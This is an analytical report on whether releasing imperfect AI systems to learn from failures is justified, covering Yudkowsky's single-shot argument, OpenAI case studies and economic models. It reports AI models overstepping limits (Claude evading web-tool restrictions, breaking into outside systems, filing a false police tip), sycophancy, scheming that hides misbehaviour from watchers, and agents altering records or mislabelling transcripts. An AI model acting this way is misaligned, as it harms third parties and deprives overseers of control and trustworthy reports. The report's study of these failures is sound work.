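# The Ethics of Accepting Limited AI Harms in Order to Learn How to Make AI Safe

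## What does it mean to accept limited AI harms in order to learn?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release systems they know are imperfect, and some of those systems hurt people. One defence of this practice is that failures do limited damage while AI is still weak, and developers who study them can make later, stronger systems safe. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has made this argument for years. Some critics doubt that the lessons will carry over to the systems that matter most. Others object that the public never agreed to take part in the experiment.

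Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable values. Misalignment ranges from an assistant doing something its user never wanted to a system undermining human control. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether or not the public is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats use by the company's own staff as a stage of deployment between research and outside release. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what developers learn from each one to make the next one safer.

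In this report, harm is bounded when its total stays far below a catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Because "bounded" refers to total harm, a single death is a bounded harm even though the person who died has lost everything. Informed consent is agreement that a competent person gives freely, understanding the risks.

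### One try or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known reason to doubt that people will learn enough from failures. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Such a system might, for instance, be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. According to this single-shot premise, the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would be final, so nobody could learn from it in time.

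Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from failure. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas hold up. He also grants that they can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems, whose errors people survive, but he doubts they can learn enough this way about stronger ones. Some problems may not show up at all in weak systems, and others may return after a first patch seemed to fix them. If an AI has no realistic way to overpower its operators, they cannot observe what it would do if it had one. A capable enough system might also behave well on purpose while people are watching, and from then on its good behaviour would be poor evidence that it is safe. Yudkowsky guesses that this kind of deception would begin midway through the order in which alignment problems appear, so about half of them would first appear after it. Nobody has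 observed that order, but his underlying worry does not depend on the guess.

He concedes that researchers could provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. But he thinks this is a lot to ask, because they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find fixes that still work when the problems occur outside the laboratory.

The usual reply is that AI improves step by step. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post OpenAI published in early 2025, contrasts a "discontinuous world" with a "continuous world". In a discontinuous world, AGI arrives as a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing power, and people can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI says it used to think this way. It now expects a continuous world, in which the first AGI is one point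 along a series of ever more useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company concludes that in this world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued at the TED conference on 11 April 2025 that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them to the world and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He was responding to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, who had objected that the safety record Altman cited was weak evidence when the power of the technology is growing exponentially. Matthew Raine, whose teenage son had died after long exchanges with ChatGPT, later challenged Altman's remark before the US Senate.

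Altman was still making the case in August 2026, in an interview that 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarised in Chinese. He said that OpenAI releases each generation of models to a huge number of users as soon as it can and watches for alignment failures there, instead of studying them in private. He added that the predicted doom had not come and that people should revise their forecasts. But Yudkowsky also expects humanity to survive weak systems, so its survival so far does not favour either view.

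Smooth progress does not refute the single-shot premise either. Capability can rise steadily while failures go from repairable to unsurvivable. It therefore matters how closely the last system whose failure is survivable resembles the first whose failure is not, and that depends on the size of the steps between systems. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, cites Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a good deal from earlier ones.

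In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that already felt like jumps. He expects the worst jumps to be those where a new ability both defeats the old safeguards and makes their failure more dangerous. OpenAI allows for this possibility in the post that describes the continuous world, where it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

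### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write several coherent paragraphs. In the 2025 post, the company cites this decision as an example of discontinuous thinking and attributes it to the outsized caution of people who expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused his former employer of rewriting history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said none of this was based on a belief that AGI would arrive all at once.

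Brundage is mostly right about the documents. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the full model. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, and it did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), followed by one with 355 million in May and, according to its six-month review, one with 774 million. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out about nine months after the first version. The February announcement counts slightly against Brundage because it promised only a further discussion in six months, and OpenAI did not present staged release as a method until May. He is also defending his own work, since he co-wrote that announcement.

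The caution produced findings, mostly from surveys and experiments, with very little harm to anyone. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the largest was only slightly more credible than the one before it. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on four ideologies and showed that it could then write propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, and judged that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

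The quarrel matters beyond the historical record. If GPT-2 counts as iterative deployment, then iterative deployment can include holding back the strongest version while people study weaker ones, and someone can argue for learning from release without arguing for releasing fast. Nolan also reports Brundage's deeper worry about the burden of proof. Brundage read the 2025 post as asking for overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts on a concern, while the company otherwise keeps releasing models. Mowshowitz adds that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Releasing in steps let OpenAI test whether those fears were right while it could still switch the model off.

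### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case for early release goes like this:

1. AI systems will fail in ways that hurt people, however carefully developers prepare.
2. While the systems are weak, the harm from these failures stays bounded.
3. The failures teach developers things that tests before release cannot.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. So releasing systems early, in steps, leads to less total harm than keeping them back until they are strong.

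The first four premises are claims of fact, with uneven support. Few people dispute the first. For the third, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and related models, OpenAI had reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This is decent evidence about misuse, which depends on the ingenuity of many strangers, but weaker evidence about misalignment, since a developer can provoke at least some alignment failures in a closed test. Yudkowsky attacks the fourth premise, and OpenAI's own wording, "not definitive", is much weaker than the full premise.

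The second and third premises are also in tension. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman urged people to "accept bounded risks", which he described as risks that developers understand, and to refuse catastrophic ones. But developers have little to learn from taking a risk they already understand, and less reason to be confident that the damage will stay small if they don't understand it. The argument is strongest when a developer can cap the damage without knowing what form it will take, for example by limiting the number of users or what the system can access. OpenAI says that it may restrict riskier future models to trusted users or constrained settings for this sort of reason.

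Even if all four premises are true, the fifth line follows only if three more conditions hold. First, it must be true that someone will build the stronger systems anyway, since otherwise there is nothing to prepare for. Second, early release must not speed up their development by much. Mowshowitz thinks the launch of ChatGPT did speed it up, by setting off a rush of interest and spending on AI and by bringing OpenAI capital and attention. Third, the developer must act on what it learns, even if that means stopping. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to learn when to stop.

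There remains a gap that no fact can fill. The fifth line compares totals, whereas the people whom early failures hurt and the people whom the lessons later protect are, for the most part, different people. To get from "this leads to less harm" to "a company may do this", the argument needs a moral premise:

6. Developers may rightly make the people whom early failures hurt bear that cost for the sake of others.

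Informed consent would be the simplest justification for accepting limited AI harms in order to learn, but it is mostly missing. Users who click through the terms of service have hardly agreed to failures that nobody has discovered yet, and a firm whose servers an AI agent breaks into hasn't agreed to anything. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone the technology affects should have a significant say in how it develops. That is a worthy aim, but having a say in policy falls short of consenting to a particular risk, since even a voter on the losing side has had a say. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", a complaint that would stand even if the experiment turned out to be useful.

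### Four different acts

"Accepting AI harms" may mean any of four acts, and defending one does little to justify the others.

The most ordinary way to accept limited harms is to release a useful product whose harms the developer foresees. The developer justifies the release by its benefit to users, so it would make sense even if nobody learned anything from it. Altman made this argument in October 2026, when he told a Politico podcast that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he would not give those up even for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than harm with AI.

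Altman's TED remark defends something different, which is releasing a system partly in order to learn. He made the argument again on 18 November 2026 at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several companies and into government systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he called the break-ins learning experiences and said that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. Unlike the first justification, this one requires someone to look for the failures, record them and change the next system. If a company would have released the same product in the same way with no plan to study it, learning was not its reason for the release, even if it later calls an accident a lesson.

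In both cases the developer would be glad if nobody got hurt. Engineers can learn a great deal from a near miss, such as when a monitor stops an agent just before it does damage.

The third act is to allow an accident one could prevent, in the hope that it will be a warning shot, a smaller AI failure that alerts the public to the danger of a larger one. The person who allows it could be a developer, but also an official or a campaigner who wants AI restricted. A quiet near miss is of little use for this purpose, because the damage is what frightens people. The fourth act is to cause such an accident on purpose, harming people who would have been safe if the person had done nothing. Whether the prospect of averting a catastrophe could ever excuse either act is a separate question from the argument for early release. That argument is about what developers learn from a failure, and they can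 learn a good deal from one that gets no publicity.

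## What harm have released AI systems done, and what was learned from it?

People who argue for releasing AI systems early assume that failures teach developers things they could not have learned with less harm. AI companies have described several failures in enough detail for outsiders to check that assumption. Checking it means asking roughly the same questions about each failure: whom it hurt, how long the developer took to notice, what the developer changed, whether anyone measured the effect of the change, and whether a careful tester could have learned the same lesson beforehand.

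Most of the evidence comes from the companies that released the systems. They know the most about what happened, but they benefit from appearing to have learned from it, so their admissions of error deserve more trust than their reports of success.

### The misuse of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. Customers' programs sent text to the model and received text back, but OpenAI kept control of the model itself. This let the company watch how people used it and cut off those who abused it. OpenAI started with a small private group, limited how much text each customer could generate, and tried new uses with a few customers first.

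OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

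The company did not publish how many victims there were or how quickly it caught abusers, though it admitted it was slow where it had no clear policy. The most likely victims of the spam were people who had never used GPT-3.

As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. The cap was based on an expert forecast and on earlier influence operations, in which people had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI then tested longer texts in a pilot study, found that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and published the result. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

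OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models were a poor guide to the abuse it was seeing. Some tests covered only one narrow problem, such as bias about gender and occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although the danger lay in what the model wrote freely. The company built its own measures of toxic text, along with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for hate speech, self-harm and other forbidden content. It then used the classifiers to filter its models' training data. OpenAI said it believed its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it gave no numbers.

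OpenAI had already listed spam among its fears about GPT-2 in 2019, so people could foresee it without a release. The release showed how common spam and other petty abuse were compared with political lies, and this would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. But OpenAI learned much of this from restricted access and small pilots, so the case supports cautious release more than fast release.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

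On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

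The fault came from how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a response a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

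OpenAI's automated tests before launch had good results, as did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

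By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for up to five days.

Nobody knows how much harm the model did in that time. OpenAI did not estimate how many people had quarrelled with someone or made a bad decision because the model encouraged them. That spring, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a million of them had acted on bad advice from the model, that would be 500 people, and few of them would have known that the model was at fault.

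On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy, might let volunteers try some versions early, and would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI announced them four days after it began to withdraw the update, too early to measure whether they worked.

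OpenAI could have learned most of this before release. It knew about the risk of sycophancy, its own rules discouraged the behaviour, and its testers had noticed a problem. It could have tested for sycophancy without exposing anyone to harm.

The A/B test was a small, staged release of the kind that defenders of iterative deployment recommend. It failed to catch the model's flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. Exposing fewer people at first is little help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing.

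The release showed how people were using ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not have learned in a laboratory. The company wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

### Conversations about suicide

Some people who seek personal advice from chatbots are thinking of suicide. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called the case a tragedy.

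OpenAI has conceded some failures, regardless of how any lawsuit ends. In a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, it said it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content that it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan that OpenAI set out in early September 2025 for the following 120 days. OpenAI had begun to send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied the safety rules more consistently. It planned stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services, and a way for users to name a trusted contact. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries were to advise the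 company.

Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week may have talked to ChatGPT and still died by suicide, in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed and dated to 10 September. Fortune explained that he started from a figure of about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10 per cent of those people used ChatGPT. Fortune also cited the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or roughly 13,800 a week, which would give an estimate closer to 1,400 by the same method.

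The 10 per cent in this estimate is an assumption. The calculation used no data from ChatGPT conversations, so it cannot show whether any of these people mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, let alone whether ChatGPT made things worse. Altman said "We probably didn't save their lives", offering the figure as a measure of missed chances to help, not as a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated from actual conversations that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so this would be 750,000 people a week, and the number of users was still growing. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figure shows how many people a failure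 could reach, not how many ChatGPT has harmed.

The estimate is also rough, because such conversations are rare. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for an uncommon disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that is right 99 per cent of the time will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. The true share could be lower than 0.15 per cent because of false alarms, or higher because of conversations the system misses.

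On the same day, OpenAI reported how much an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had improved ChatGPT's responses in three areas. A response counted as a failure if it did not fully comply with the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
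| Estimated fall in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard conversations, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same score after the update | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations from real-world scenarios and reported that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on them. This result matters more than most of the other scores because the company had already identified long conversations as a weakness.

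This is the most thoroughly measured case here. OpenAI used several methods, and they all support the same conclusion. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from different models, so the result depends less on the company's own software.

There are still reasons for caution. The clinicians found smaller gains than OpenAI estimated for real use, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose the hard conversations because models were likely to fail on them. If it chose them based on where older models had failed, part of the new model's apparent improvement would come from that selection. The figures also measure only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether more people got help or fewer died, which is what the families care about.

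By the spring of 2025, OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. The weak points were long conversations and emotional reliance, and testers could have looked for both. In May 2025, in its account of the flattering update, the company wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. In late October, almost six months later and after releasing GPT-5, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

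OpenAI learned from real use how many people were affected and how such conversations unfold. But the company already had the conversations and could probably have made a rough count earlier. People noticed the sycophancy in two days because it affected ordinary conversations everywhere. A failure late in a long private exchange is much harder to notice, and people who depend on a chatbot may be the least likely to complain about it.

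### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Testing a model can also harm outsiders. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, or evaded limits on its own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites.

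In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page had a form for public tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude filled in the form, claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

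Claude sent the tip on 18 July, 81 days before the police learned of it. They found out only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed no one had forwarded it to them. They pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. According to Bot Mutiny, they also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

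Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for this one. But the harm stayed small only because a person or system on the receiving end marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic can take little credit for it. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to search for a witness who did not exist.

A slightly earlier investigation shows why detection can take so long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. The search missed a batch of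 transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That batch contained the fourth case, which dated from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four. The search was impressive, but it came months after some of the damage. The tests were supposed to be closed, yet they affected people outside the company who had not agreed to take part. This weakens the idea that a developer must choose between learning in public and learning safely in a laboratory.

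Anthropic announced in the October report that it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. While access is off, no internal evaluation can send another false tip, but Claude is no less likely to send one when working for a customer who gives it internet access. To reduce that risk, Anthropic said it was changing how it trains the model. That change was still under way, so Anthropic could not yet measure its success.

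Better preparation would probably have prevented the false tip, since a reviewer could have noticed that the list of forbidden actions left out forms. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic adds that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so the company cannot rely on perfect instructions and needs several layers of defence.

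The underlying tendency was also already known. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, Anthropic had written that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, as Claude Opus 4.6 had before it.

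### Do the lessons carry over to stronger systems?

To measure this directly, a developer would have to apply the fixes from one generation of models unchanged to the next, then count the old failures that returned and the new ones that appeared. The published cases offer only indirect evidence.

Some of what was learned is encouraging. The classifiers OpenAI built after seeing people abuse GPT-3 became a tool for filtering training data. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned release so far, although it was significantly more capable than any earlier model and worked more autonomously. If Anthropic's judgement is right, alignment and capability can improve together, at least for a time.

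In its October update to GPT-5, OpenAI reduced a known fault by training the model specifically to avoid it. But the August version, released after the company had admitted its mistakes over GPT-4o, scored only 27 per cent on hard conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, and 50 per cent on emotional reliance. Judging the August version by these scores is a little unfair, because they apply a standard that OpenAI seems to have finished only later. Even so, what OpenAI learned in the spring did not automatically carry over to the next model; the company had to turn it into a definition, a test and a round of training.

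A lesson from one release can also fail to hold for a later one. In 2022 OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow users' intentions, and that customers liked models that were less likely to produce harmful or false text. Safety and popularity seemed to go together, though the company warned that they would not always do so. In the A/B test of April 2025, users liked a model that was worse for them, so a developer who had treated the earlier finding as a general rule would have mistaken the model's popularity for a sign that it was safe.

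Work on simulated crises shows a similar pattern. Researchers at Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in test scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it also describes four further ways in which models fail. Its examples include an agent that alters records, one that hides a change to computer code, and one that mislabels a transcript. Progress on one test evidently did not remove the wider problem, although the post does not establish whether these failures are new or had gone unnoticed.

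This evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that lessons carry over. Tools and habits seem to last, such as keeping good records, testing for faults that users enjoy, and letting a tester's unease stop a launch. Particular fixes work on the faults they target, but developers have to recheck them on every new model. This is useful, but it falls well short of showing that experience with today's systems will make a far more powerful one safe.

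It also leaves Yudkowsky's main worry largely unaddressed. He fears a system that behaves well because people are watching, but GPT-4o flattered people openly and Claude left its false tip in the police website's records. The hidden code change and the mislabelled transcript are closer to what he has in mind, and it is somewhat reassuring that researchers can already study such behaviour while the damage is still small. But those researchers were looking for it, whereas Anthropic did not find out until August that Claude had broken into a real system in January, during a test that everyone believed was sealed off.

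## When is the lesson worth more than the harm?

A developer can learn something true and useful from a failure even when the harm, to the developer or to other people, outweighs the value of the lesson. Since 2023 several economists have built models of this trade-off for AI. They disagree about whether uncertainty over AI's harms is a reason to use it sooner or to wait, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

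### Learning only from use

The simplest model comes from the economist Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). A social planner, who wants the best total outcome for everyone, decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use for one period brings a benefit *b*. If AI is harmful, full use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew AI was harmful would stop its use. At the start, the planner knows only that AI is harmful with probability µ. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

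Gans assumes that only real use can reveal the damage, which he calls learning by doing. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out in the first period rises in proportion to use, reaching 50 per cent at half use and 100 per cent at full use. If no damage appears, the planner grows more confident that AI is safe. A planner who began with a 0.3 probability that AI is harmful (µ = 0.3) and saw no damage at half use should lower µ to about 0.18.

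A planner who could learn nothing would simply compare the benefit with the expected damage, and adopt AI if µ is at most *b*/*d*. Learning adds a second term. Full use in the first period is worth *b* − µ*d* on average. With probability 1 − µ, AI is harmless and the planner goes on using it, which is worth δ*b* today. With probability µ it is harmful, and the planner stops and gets nothing more. The total is

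*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b*

and this is at least zero when

µ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

The January 2024 draft gives the denominator of this fraction as *d* − δ*b*, which contradicts the payoff in the same proof. With that denominator, the planner would accept some gambles that lose more than they gain.

With *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI without learning if µ is at most 0.20. With learning, the limit rises to 1.9/5.9, or about 0.32. (The misprinted formula would give 0.46.) At µ = 0.3, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.5, because the benefit is 1 and the expected damage is 1.5. But there is a 70 per cent chance that AI proves harmless and the planner gains a further 0.9, which adds 0.63 on average. The expected gain from learning exceeds the first-period loss by 0.13, so the planner should adopt AI.

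The lesson has this value only because the planner acts on it. A planner who carried on regardless of what the first period showed would lose 0.5 at once and another 0.45 later.

The gain also depends on noticing the damage. If full use exposed the damage only 88 per cent of the time, the gain at µ = 0.3 would disappear, because the planner would too often mistake a harmful system for a safe one. Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins shows that developers cannot count on even that detection rate.

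By "reversible", Gans means that people can stop using AI, not that they can undo the damage it has already done. If they can't stop, the answer changes. Suppose nearly everyone has adopted AI and a few people are deciding whether to join them in the first period or wait. By waiting, they can see how the others fare and stay out if AI proves harmful. They lose that option if they join and can't stop, an expected loss of δµ(*d* − *b*) per unit of use. Their own experience would protect hardly anyone, since almost everyone already uses AI. So full use is right only if *b* − µ*d* is at least δµ(*d* − *b*). In the example, that means µ can be at most about 0.12.

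| Best choice in the first period (*b* = 1, *d* = 5, δ = 0.9) | Full use | Partial use | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use teaches nothing | µ up to 0.20 | never | µ above 0.20 |
| Use teaches, and people can stop | µ up to 0.32 | never | µ above 0.32 |
| Use teaches, but people cannot stop | µ up to 0.12 | µ from 0.12 to 0.23 | µ above 0.23 |

The draft's formula gives 0.27 as the upper end of partial use, but under the draft's payoff function the expected value becomes negative at about 0.23.

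The same uncertainty can justify faster or slower adoption, depending on whether adoption can be reversed. At µ = 0.15, a planner who can stop should adopt AI fully, while one who can't should hold back about a quarter of possible use. The version Gans published in 2025 keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. In a commentary, Gans (2024) also called for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

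Real AI systems differ in whether their failures can be reversed. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. The failure Yudkowsky fears is irreversible by definition.

### If time or tests can teach the same lesson

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they assume that learning comes with time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back.

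As long as no disaster happens, people become steadily more confident that none will, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. People therefore learn nothing extra from early adoption, which exposes more sectors to a disaster. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and a sector has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

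Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that the damage it could do grows with its power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

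Taken literally, the assumption about learning is strange, because the disaster could happen just as soon even if nobody used the technology. The two economists defend it as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption may teach people about the dangers, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

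We learn little from waiting unless somebody uses the time to investigate. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's argument, says that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. It lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in earnest. These harms depend on how millions of people respond to the technology and to one another, so it is reasonable to assume that we must learn about them by doing. That assumption is a poor one for flattery or a tendency to work around restrictions, because a developer can test for these without any public use.

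Gans calls any learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning" and gives a formula for its value. With the numbers above and µ = 0.3, a laboratory with a 54 per cent chance of finding the damage, if it exists, is worth as much as a full release that would find it for certain, because nobody suffers the first period's loss while the laboratory is testing. A release therefore has to teach enough more than testing to outweigh the harm it causes.

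A middle course is to release the system to a small group first, but this works badly in Gans's reversible case. At µ = 0.3, a trial on less than about 42 per cent of the full scale is pure loss, because even a clean result would leave the planner too worried to continue. The trial has to reach about 78 per cent before it breaks even. These figures depend on his assumption that the chance of discovering a fault rises in strict proportion to use, which is too pessimistic for many faults. If a drug gives half its users a rash, for example, a small trial is enough to reveal it.

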